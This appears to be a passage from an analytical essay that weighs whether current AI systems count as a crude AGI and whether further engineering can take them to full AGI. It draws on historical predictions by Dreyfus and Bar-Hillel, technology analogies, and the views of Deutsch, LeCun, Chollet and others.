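Dreyfus is right about that sentence, but his 1965 paper made a much larger claim. It divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that two of them depend on specifically human ways of processing information. He put chess in one of those two, and said that significant progress there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". But Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997 (Science History Institute, *Thinking Machines*), was a digital computer that relied on the massive search Sutton describes. Dreyfus had noticed that programs using plain calculation did at least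 as well as those imitating human rules of thumb, wherever anyone had compared them, but he didn't conclude that much faster calculation might be enough for chess.

A digital computer did eventually succeed at chess, as Simon predicted, though thirty years later than he expected. Dreyfus was right about the date but wrong about what success would take. The chess result is therefore fairly favorable to premise 3.

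Bar-Hillel's encounter with computer chess shows when the first-step argument works best. In October 1967 he was about to tell a conference that a program's good play over the first six or seven moves is no reason to expect good play afterwards. The day before his talk, Papert told the same audience that a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted that he seemed to have been wrong, and later went to MIT to play the program himself. According to Forbes, the program played standard opening moves, each within a second or so, until Bar-Hillel deliberately made a move that no expert would recommend. It then took about a minute and a half to reply and made a terrible mistake.

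The program's opening moves were good because they followed the book, so they were poor evidence of how it would play without it. An early success is weak evidence whenever it depends on something that will run out before the goal is reached. But Bar-Hillel's explanation of how such programs improved also supports his opponents' case. He said that Greenblatt had not tamed the computer and that the computer's failures had trained Greenblatt to write better programs. He meant this to weaken the claims made for the machine, but it is also a fair description of engineering, and chess programs kept improving until no human could beat them.

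Chess is only one of the four fields that Dreyfus said were stagnating, along with translation, pattern recognition and problem solving. Michael Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks outperformed humans in all of them except problem solving. Dreyfus had said that programs built on explicit rules would not be enough, and translation and pattern recognition improved through a different approach, so he deserves some credit there.

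However, Dreyfus didn't see which approach would work. In 1972 he dismissed the research associated with Frank Rosenblatt in a single sentence, saying that it had produced extravagant promises and no interesting results. Rosenblatt's perceptron was a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks. By comparing promises with results, Dreyfus had misjudged the approach that eventually succeeded. Neither an early success nor a long period of poor results proves whether an approach will eventually work.

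### How much a first success is worth

Early success can be evidence that an approach will reach the last step, but it doesn't guarantee it. The evidence is weaker the more likely the early success would have been even if the approach couldn't get that far.

Probability theory makes this exact. A "hidden obstacle" is something between a crude AGI and the goal that known methods cannot overcome, so premise 3 is true only if there isn't one. To use invented numbers, suppose that before anyone has built a crude AGI, you give a probability of 0.3 that there is no hidden obstacle. You think researchers would have a 0.9 chance of building a crude AGI if there is no hidden obstacle, and a 0.4 chance if there is one.

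Imagine 1,000 worlds that fit these numbers. In 300 of them the path is clear, and researchers build a crude AGI in 270. In the other 700 there is an obstacle, and they still build one in 280. So a crude AGI appears in 550 worlds, and the path is clear in 270 of those:

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28) ≈ 0.49

The first success has raised the probability that no obstacle lies ahead from 0.3 to about 0.49. That is a big change, but an obstacle is still slightly more likely than not.

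The result depends heavily on the chance of building a crude AGI when there is an obstacle. The table varies only this chance and keeps the 0.3 and the 0.9 fixed.

| Chance of a crude AGI if an obstacle lies ahead | Probability of a clear path after seeing one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the first success provides no evidence, because it was equally likely either way. Dreyfus's tree-climber belongs in that row. People can climb trees whether or not climbing leads to the moon, so a man in a tree is no evidence about the route. The analogy is persuasive because we already know this about trees. It can't settle whether a crude AGI is similar, which is the question in dispute.

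One reason to put the number low is that researchers tried for more than half a century to build a system that could handle many unrelated tasks, and their approaches kept failing. If building a crude AGI were as easy as climbing a tree, somebody would probably have done it in the 1970s.

There are also reasons to put it high. Models learn from an enormous amount of writing by competent people, so they may produce a lot of competent-looking work without the ability those people had, much as Greenblatt's program played good openings. Mitchell describes a related problem called shortcut learning, in which a system learns statistical associations that give the right answers on its training data for the wrong reasons. A system could succeed at many tasks in these ways and then fail in unfamiliar situations.

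The starting probability matters too. With the original 0.9 and 0.4, somebody who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.2, and somebody who starts at 0.6 ends at about 0.77. They can agree on how strongly the first success supports premise 3 and still disagree about how likely the premise is. Somebody who chose a starting probability after being impressed by a chatbot has already used some of the evidence that a crude AGI provides, and has to avoid counting it again.

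What happens after the first step is also evidence, which the comparison with a man in a tree leaves out. Suppose the crude system improves a lot over the next few years, and that this had a 0.8 chance of happening on a clear path and a 0.5 chance on a blocked one. The probability of a clear path then rises from 0.49 to about 0.61. A few years without improvement would lower it. Ten years of progress therefore provide much more evidence than one demonstration, although if an obstacle lies just before the goal, all the earlier progress would look the same as on a clear path.

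### When the first step is already general

Most examples in the first-step literature are programs that did one thing. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but couldn't hold a conversation about the game. Getting to general intelligence meant going from one ability to thousands, and nothing in a chess program showed how to do that.

Anyone who accepts the argument's second premise accepts that a crude AGI has already made the jump from narrow to general ability, so they can't also object that the system is narrow. The objection based on Mitchell's version of the fallacy is therefore much weaker here. GPT-3 already fit poorly on her list of narrow systems, because the same model could write a story, answer questions and translate. The objection could regain its force if a model's apparent generality turned out to be a very large collection of unconnected narrow skills.

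Bar-Hillel's version of the argument applies in full to a crude AGI, because it never depended on the first success being narrow. He was writing about translation, a single task, and his complaint was about quality. A crude AGI can already do a wide range of tasks, but not well enough, so all that remains is to improve quality, and he thought people underestimate how hard that is.

Self-driving cars are a more recent example of that distance. Mitchell collects predictions that they would be common by 2020, including one from Elon Musk, who promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year. Prototypes had been driving themselves for years by then. The remaining problem was rare and strange situations, which a prototype can fail to handle and still impress people. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry paying passengers in some cities,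 so here too the forecasters were right that it could be done, but they expected it much too early.

Generality also makes Bar-Hillel's claim easier to test. Researchers can take hundreds of tasks that an earlier version of a general system did badly and count how many a later version does well, whereas a single translation program gives them only one task's history to examine. If doing a task badly is a poor sign that a system will ever do it well, the later version should still do most of those tasks badly.

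The count needs careful interpretation because the tasks aren't independent. One change in training can improve many of them at once, and a shared weakness can hold many back. Developers also work hardest on tasks that people measure and computers can check. A high count would therefore be good evidence about tasks of that sort, but much weaker evidence about work like running a hospital.

### Flight, fission and fusion

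People who argue about first steps usually reach for other technologies, and three of them come up often.

| Technology | First working version | First useful version | New principle needed in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | The Wright brothers' flights, December 1903 | A scheduled passenger service, January 1914 | No |
| Nuclear fission | A controlled chain reaction, December 1942 | A bomb, July 1945; electricity for a grid, June 1954 | No |
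| Nuclear fusion | A full-scale thermonuclear explosion, November 1952 | No commercial electricity as of late 2026 | Disputed |

Flight is the best example for the engineering view. The Wright brothers' longest flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. Just over ten years later, a Florida airline was running scheduled passenger flights across Tampa Bay. Many inventions had improved the engines, controls and airframes, but the aeroplanes of 1914 stayed up for the same reason as the one in 1903.

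Fission technology also developed quickly once a reactor had worked. The Manhattan Project exploded the first bomb less than three years after the first controlled chain reaction. A Soviet power station at Obninsk began supplying electricity nine years after the first bomb. The plutonium bomb required a very difficult invention, a way to crush a ball of metal evenly from all sides, but the physics of the chain reaction was already known.

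Fusion started with an even more impressive success, a test explosion in November 1952 that released about as much energy as ten million tons of TNT. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. More than seventy years later, nobody sells electricity from fusion. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. That was a major scientific result, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

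A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to compress and heat its fuel. A power station can't use this method because it has to release energy in manageable amounts for years without destroying itself, so the first success with fusion did little to help with the peaceful goal. With both fission and fusion, the weapon also came well before the power station, which is a reason to ask about dangerous and beneficial AI separately.

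Fusion power may not need a new scientific principle. Physicists understand the reactions well, and much of the remaining difficulty is in confining hot fuel, finding materials that survive the neutrons, and producing power at a price customers would pay. If those are the only obstacles, fusion has been an engineering problem for a very long time, and engineers have not yet solved it. Someone could likewise accept that only engineering remains between us and very capable AI, and still reasonably expect that engineering to take until the end of the century.

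These three cases can't provide a base rate, meaning the share of early successes that reach their goal by engineering alone. People bring them up because they are famous, and technologies tend to become famous by succeeding or by failing at enormous expense. Thousands of prototypes that led nowhere have been forgotten. Even if the three were a random sample, and two had reached their goal by engineering alone, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 9% to 99%.

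The answer also depends on what counts as the first success. The Montgolfier brothers' balloon carried people into the air in 1783, 120 years before the Wright brothers flew. If that was the first success in flight, then the aeroplane required a new principle, because a balloon floats and a wing has to move through the air to produce lift. A historian can therefore use flight to support either side by choosing a different starting point. The same problem arises with AI, where the first success could be the perceptron, GPT-3 or a software agent of 2026.

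The AI examples have the same weakness. Dreyfus says that Bar-Hillel liked to collect unfulfilled prophecies, and Dreyfus clearly did too. A collection of failed predictions can show that such failures happen, but not how often.

A proper study would list projects at the time of their first success, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and apply one definition of a new principle to all of them. Medicine has something close to this, because companies register drug trials before they know the results, and roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. There is no such register for ambitious technologies in general, and even if there were, people would disagree about what counts as a new principle. The 0.3 in the worked example therefore has to come from an argument about what AI in particular is missing, since it can't come from the history of technology. The physicist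 David Deutsch tries to provide such an argument.

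## The case that the missing part is an idea

Deutsch, who works at Oxford and founded the field of quantum computing, made his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. He has no doubt about premise 1. He told the psychologist Steven Pinker, in a conversation Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer with enough memory and time think as well as a person. Deutsch said people lack the knowledge to write that program.

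In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge, and he says this is the property people should want in an AGI. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain new knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Deutsch thinks adjusting the probabilities of existing theories can't be enough, because somebody has to come up with the theories first.

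Besides fitting the data, a good explanation has to be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. *Book Review*, a summary of his book, gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. The theory is testable but not worth testing, because it doesn't explain why the dose is one kilogram and not two.

### Why better performance isn't supposed to help

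Someone who writes a temperature converter can specify beforehand the right output for every input. Deutsch asks what the equivalent specification would be for a program that has to find a new explanation of dark matter. If the programmers had a list of acceptable explanations, they would already have done the physics. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum discussion, quotes this part of the essay and disputes it.

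Deutsch concludes that the techniques for writing other software can't produce general intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Arnold, 2013), he says that better performance at the tasks computers already do can't produce it either, "no matter by how much". His examples are chess programs and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy. A grandmaster can explain why a knight seemed worth sacrificing and write a book about it, but a chess program can't. In his 2019 essay, he adds that every improvement in chess programs since 1948 came from restricting their search more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. If AI improves this way, decades of success in chess have brought nobody closer to a machine that might invent a different game. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists "Progress in AI is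 not progress in AGI" among the points of one of his talks.

The chess example is dated, because a language model can now write a passable account of why a grandmaster gave up a knight. Deutsch could answer that the model borrows from explanations people have already written.

One participant in the forum discussion objected that a program doesn't need a list of right answers. It could generate hypotheses, work out their consequences and compare them with the data. On this view, creativity is just search guided by experience, and only engineering remains. Another participant replied that this was like saying dark matter is just physics, which may be true but doesn't help anyone work out how to do it.

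The objection works well where a computer can recognise a better answer, as with a formal proof, but less well for dark matter. Countless bad theories of dark matter also fit the data, and nobody has written a program that reliably scores how hard an explanation is to vary.

Deutsch goes further in the 2019 essay, writing that developers will have to drop the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Both pretraining and reinforcement learning use that technique, so if he is right, premise 3 fails for the whole current approach.

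But Deutsch's own account of human origins makes this hard to accept. Evolution selected organisms only for survival and reproduction, and it produced people who create explanations. Deutsch thinks it did so by favouring people who could copy complex behaviour, such as making a fire, rather than innovators, since there was hardly any innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks copying such behaviour requires guessing what the other person is trying to achieve, so the ability to create explanations arose because it made people better imitators. Pretraining also rewards a model for imitating people.

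Deutsch distinguishes this kind of imitation from "aping", which copies behaviour without understanding and works only when the behaviour is fairly simple. He could reply that pretraining might produce only very elaborate aping. But we would have to study the models to find out, because on his own theory pressure to imitate can sometimes produce thought.

Deutsch's best-known test for theories of the mind doesn't settle the matter either. He states it in *My opinion about theories of consciousness, creativity or artificial general intelligence* as "If you haven't programmed it, you haven't understood it." This doesn't mean that people can't produce a program without understanding it, and Chalmers replied to Aleksander that machine learning may let them do that. Deutsch's book does suggest that understanding has to come first. According to a passage in *If you can't program it, you haven't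 understood it* (2024), the field has made no progress because nobody understands creativity, and once somebody does, "programming it will not be difficult".

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to the Aeon essay with a much more ordinary explanation. He blamed weak hardware, a lack of money for AGI research, and the difficulty of making many complex components work together. Arnold quotes this reply but credits it to Ray Kurzweil. Researchers have since gained the hardware and the money, and AI systems have become far more general, which somewhat supports Goertzel's explanation. But most of the money went into large networks trained on text, whereas Goertzel had wanted to fund people who would build integrated systems out of many parts.

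### A jump instead of a climb

Deutsch expects the breakthrough to be sudden because he thinks that general intelligence is a form of universality and that universality doesn't come in degrees. Number systems are one of his examples. *Book Review* explains that the ancient Greek system had a limit on the numbers it could represent. Roman numerals had no such limit but became very unwieldy. The digits 0 to 9, with the value of each depending on its position, can represent any number.

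Electronics has an even simpler example. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. In a circuit made only of these gates, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Such a circuit therefore can't reverse its input, even with a billion gates. With the addition of a NOT gate, which does reverse its input, circuits can compute every possible function of 0s and 1s. Further kinds of gate may make a circuit faster or smaller, but they can't extend what circuits can compute.

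*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch as saying that AI should arrive in such a jump, "starting from something much less powerful". Imitating a person, by contrast, comes in degrees, so he thinks chatbots could become much better at it without getting any closer to thinking.

The missing part could be quite small. In the Aeon essay, Deutsch argues that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information for how to do it must be in the relatively few genetic differences between us and chimpanzees. He thought it plausible that only a single idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. But a participant in the forum discussion pointed out that if intelligence requires four components and chimpanzees have three, the fourth may be small but would be useless to someone who hadn't built the other three. The genetic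 argument also gives some support to the engineering view, because evolution produced the ability to create explanations through small changes that didn't depend on anyone having an idea.

The claim that explaining is universal, as some number systems and sets of logic gates are, is a conjecture. Mathematicians can prove that a set of gates is universal because they have an exact definition of what the gates have to compute. Nobody has a comparable definition of "create an explanation". Pinker rejects the claim. He told Deutsch that intelligence is an algorithm, or a set of them, that solves some problems in some environments and not others, and he saw no reason for one system to do everything. If he is right, abilities may have to be developed one by one, with no single idea that makes the rest possible.

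### What would follow from a real crude AGI

Deutsch's theory implies that better hardware could turn a crude AGI into a better one. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he said that all hardware limits on human thought come down to speed and memory, and that technology can extend both. In his 2019 essay, he concludes that people can think anything an AGI can, and uses this to argue that AGIs won't be to us as we are to insects. The same reasoning applies to AGIs. If a program really did create explanations, but slowly and with a poor memory, better hardware would let it think anything that any mind can think.

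So if Deutsch accepted that a crude AGI of this kind existed, he would have little reason to say that another great idea was missing, but he denies that such an AGI exists. In the conversation with Pinker, which seems to date from late 2023, he said he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon and didn't think ChatGPT was creative. Pinker thought it was "pretty creative", and pointed to a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website. Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

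Two minds with the same range can still differ enormously in what they know. Patel asked whether adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, but that they might first have to learn much of the culture that quantum computing belongs to. He counts such differences as software, so a new AGI could run on excellent hardware and still know very little. It would have to learn, and Deutsch told Pinker that improving its own hardware would require experiments, which take time however fast it thinks.

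His essay compares creating an AGI to raising a child. It also describes prehistoric people who had all the mental potential of modern people but invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If that history is right, a crude AGI could have an unlimited range and still achieve very little for a long time. More engineering would be enough to remove its limits of speed and memory, but not to make it knowledgeable or wise.

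More recently, Altman asked Deutsch to imagine a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. To his credit, that makes his position open to refutation. But hardly any human could pass the test. A crude AGI that produced small, clumsy explanations could exist for years before one of its successors passed, so a model's failure wouldn't show that Deutsch was right.

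### People who name a missing mechanism

Other critics have described what they think is missing in enough detail for someone to try to build it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines need a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change and how an action would affect it. A machine could then compare possible actions before taking one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training systems to predict an abstract summary of what comes next. He thinks systems trained to predict every detail waste most of their computation. A driver, for example, can predict that a tree will stay where it is without predicting how every leaf will move.

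LeCun has supported this with arithmetic. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at about two bytes each, has had about 20 trillion bytes of training text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, more than 1,100 trillion bytes have reached the child's brain through the eyes, over fifty times as much as the model's training text. He concludes that text alone can't teach a machine what a small child knows about the physical world.

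The calculation shows that the child receives more raw data, but not that the child needs it. Most visual input is repetitive, and children born blind still develop general intelligence. Developers can also train existing kinds of models on images and video, so a shortage of visual data doesn't by itself mean that a new principle is needed.

LeCun also argues that models which write one token at a time are more likely to go wrong as their answers get longer, because small risks of error build up as they did in the 20-step task. At a one in a thousand risk per token, almost every 10,000-token answer would fail. This calculation assumes that models can't notice and correct their mistakes, so it doesn't apply to the extent that they can.

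LeCun's own approach has produced some results. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. With it, robot arms could pick up and move objects in laboratories that had contributed none of the training data. That is encouraging but a long way from general intelligence. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

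François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, thinks the missing ability is learning new skills efficiently. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it hasn't prepared for. A table of answers to every exam question would get full marks but have no intelligence in this sense. He argues that by adding training data, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at familiar tasks without making it any better at learning unfamiliar ones.

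Chollet changed his mind about part of this in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did very well on his first set of puzzles. He said o3 adapted to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models couldn't, but that it wasn't AGI. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a laboratory working on systems that search for a short program that solves a problem, using a neural network to choose which programs to try. Neural networks and program search both already exist, so if this works, it might be closer to incremental invention than to a new principle.

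Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he helped lead the move to scaling as a co-founder of OpenAI. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He described two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models resemble the first, he said, because developers train them on huge numbers of problems similar to the ones in the tests.

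Sutskever described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. He didn't believe that a hundred times as much computing power would transform everything. A few days later he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important will continue to be missing". He thought a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. He said he had ideas about how to build one but couldn't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't judge whether they involve a new principle.

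Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the least sceptical of these researchers. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continually, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. But in December 2025 he had said that developers should push scaling as far as it goes, because it would be at least a key component of AGI and could turn out to be all of it.

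These accounts overlap a lot. Chollet, Sutskever and Hassabis all say that models need too much experience to learn something new, so they may be describing one gap in different words. Closing a real gap also may not require a conceptual advance. Hassabis puts continual learning on his list, but Genewein and colleagues, who work for him, class it as an evolution of the current approach. Critics of premise 3 therefore need to show that known methods can't fill a gap, not just that they haven't filled it yet.

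### A proof that learning can't get there

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that training a system on data about human behaviour cannot feasibly produce human-like intelligence, whatever the learning method.

They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations. For each situation s there is a set of appropriate behaviours, B_s, out of a larger set of possible behaviours, B. The engineer has to find a program A, of limited size, that does slightly better than choosing at random:

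Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

The left side is the chance that the program behaves appropriately. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random behaviour would be appropriate, and ε is a small improvement on it. The engineer also knows that a suitable program exists.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another. If the engineer had a feasible method that always worked, people could use it to solve a large class of notoriously hard problems, called NP-hard problems, quickly and with a high chance of success. Almost all computer scientists believe this is impossible, because they expect the work needed to grow explosively with the size of the problem. If the work doubles with each extra unit of input, for example, 100 units take about 10^30 steps. The paper concludes that AI systems built in the next few decades will be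 "decoys" at best.

Most of the assumptions make the engineer's task easier, by allowing perfect data, any learning method and a very low standard for success. But the method also has to work for every possible distribution of situations and behaviours, including ones that look nothing like human life. Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that human behaviour has a great deal of structure, so a proof about arbitrary distributions doesn't show that the human one is hard to learn. Similarly, finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard in general, but delivery companies still plan good routes.

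Guerzhoy thinks the proof will be difficult to repair. Anyone trying would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove things about it. They would also have to account for the learner's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others), which might happen to suit human behaviour.

The low standard for success is also a problem for the conclusion. A random string of words is almost never an appropriate reply in a conversation, and language models easily beat that standard. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, not about problems of any particular size. But it suggests that ordinary conversation is much easier to learn than the worst case. The theorem is also about human-like behaviour, and an AI system could be very capable or very dangerous without being much like a human.

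### What researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed the field for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. When asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% thought it was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

That result is often cited against the engineering view, but given the question's wording, someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a few years of small inventions to be enough. The survey therefore mostly counts against the narrow version of premise 3, which few people defend. The respondents chose to take part and may not be typical of the field, and they answered before anyone had seen the systems of 2026.

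### Which premise each of them denies

None of these critics denies that machine intelligence is possible.

| Who | What is missing | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | An understanding of how minds create explanations | 2, if an AGI must create explanations |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | A feasible way to get human-like cognition | 3, for all learning from data |
| LeCun | A model of the physical world that supports planning | 3, for language models |
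| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | 3, for more training of the same kind |
| Sutskever | Generalisation as good as a person's | 3, although scaling will keep helping |
| Hassabis | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs | 3, tentatively |
| Most AAAI respondents | The survey question doesn't specify | 3, in its narrow version |

Deutsch's place in the table depends on the definition of a crude AGI. If a crude AGI only has to handle many unrelated kinds of task, unevenly and often badly, he could agree that one exists but would then deny premise 3, because he thinks no amount of improvement at such tasks leads to a machine that creates explanations. If it has to create explanations of its own, even poor ones, he denies premise 2, and a single clear example would prove him wrong.

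## Whether the systems of 2026 are a crude AGI

Premise 2, that a crude AGI exists, got unusual attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The term was once a legal trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer was.

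OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard points out. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). He and Brockman could both be right, but in that case we learn very little from the news that AGI has arrived.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had fewer doubts. Fortune (2026) reports that he declared on X that AGI had arrived with Astra, which had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang had already said in March that AGI existed, but he based this on a very odd test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang answered that it already could, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Fortune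 (2026) noted at the time that few AI researchers accept this test.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the puzzles that Chollet created, ran the most striking test of Astra. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what the goal is, and plan a way to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, saw meaningful progress towards generalization but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Unlike most of life, the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Kamradt was applying the foundation's original standard, since it had said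 when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

Other researchers doubted OpenAI's figures. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford noticed that the company had changed several of them after the launch, including the rate at which Astra makes things up, which went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back. They suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to get the highest possible score. Live Science also reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a revised version of that index from 7 September, Astra tied for first place.

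Whether AGI already exists depends a lot on the standard used. Some academics think it does, however one judges Astra. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a Nature commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that generally intelligent systems already exist "by reasonable standards".

### The ENIAC comparison

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in 2023, is the clearest statement of the idea that AGI has arrived in a poor first version. In it, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it with loops and conditional steps, so it could do many kinds of calculation that earlier machines couldn't. Later computers were far better,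 but they didn't have to become general, because ENIAC already was.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models crossed a similar line. Earlier AI systems did only the tasks engineers had trained them for. A language model can use a description or a few examples in the prompt to take on a task its designers didn't foresee. Researchers call this in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models had many flaws, but say that fixing every one would amount to building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project". Norvig later wrote on LinkedIn that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived" (quoted in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*).

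This is a good argument for premise 2, but it supports premise 3 much less, because building bigger ENIACs could never have led to a smartphone. ENIAC used about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and operators originally set up each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches. Getting from there to a smartphone took decades of inventions, including the transistor, and nobody had yet built a working transistor when ENIAC first ran. It didn't take a new theory of computation, because Alan Turing had supplied one in 1936. His theory also told engineers exactly what a general-purpose computer must be able to do, and no comparable account exists for intelligence.

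Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They accused the two of lowering the bar, since the models of the time couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Their more interesting objection was to the claim that the most important parts of AGI already existed: "Until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route." Nobody can say that the most important parts are done without knowing what all the parts are.

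That seems right, but Marcus and Davis couldn't know the route either, which counts against their claim in the same passage that AGI was probably at least a few paradigm shifts away.

### OpenAI's charter

According to Business Standard, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra meets this standard. The model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Those scores are impressive for a machine working largely alone, but without human scores on the same tasks, they don't show that it outperforms people. Read literally, the charter's definition also covers physical work such as nursing and plumbing, which Astra doesn't do.

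A system that did meet the charter's definition would not be crude, because it would outperform people at most paid work, probably including much of the engineering used to improve it. The rest of the argument would then start from a much stronger position.

Profit alone is a worse standard. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

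### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus and Bengio, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use a theory of human intelligence based on about a century of mental testing. They divide intelligence into ten broad abilities worth ten points each and adapt human tests to measure them. A system needs all 100 points to qualify as AGI.

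| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seventeen of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and ten came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Retrieval and speed didn't improve, and neither model could store new long-term memories. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on a test that Marcus himself helped to write, so the 2023 complaint about multiplication is out of date.

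The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so its scores are for systems at least a year older than Astra.

GPT-5 clearly fails this standard, but in just the way one would expect of a crude AGI. It has nine very different abilities to some degree, is excellent at three of them, and completely lacks the tenth. So someone can accept this strict definition of AGI, deny that GPT-5 meets it, and still agree with premise 2.

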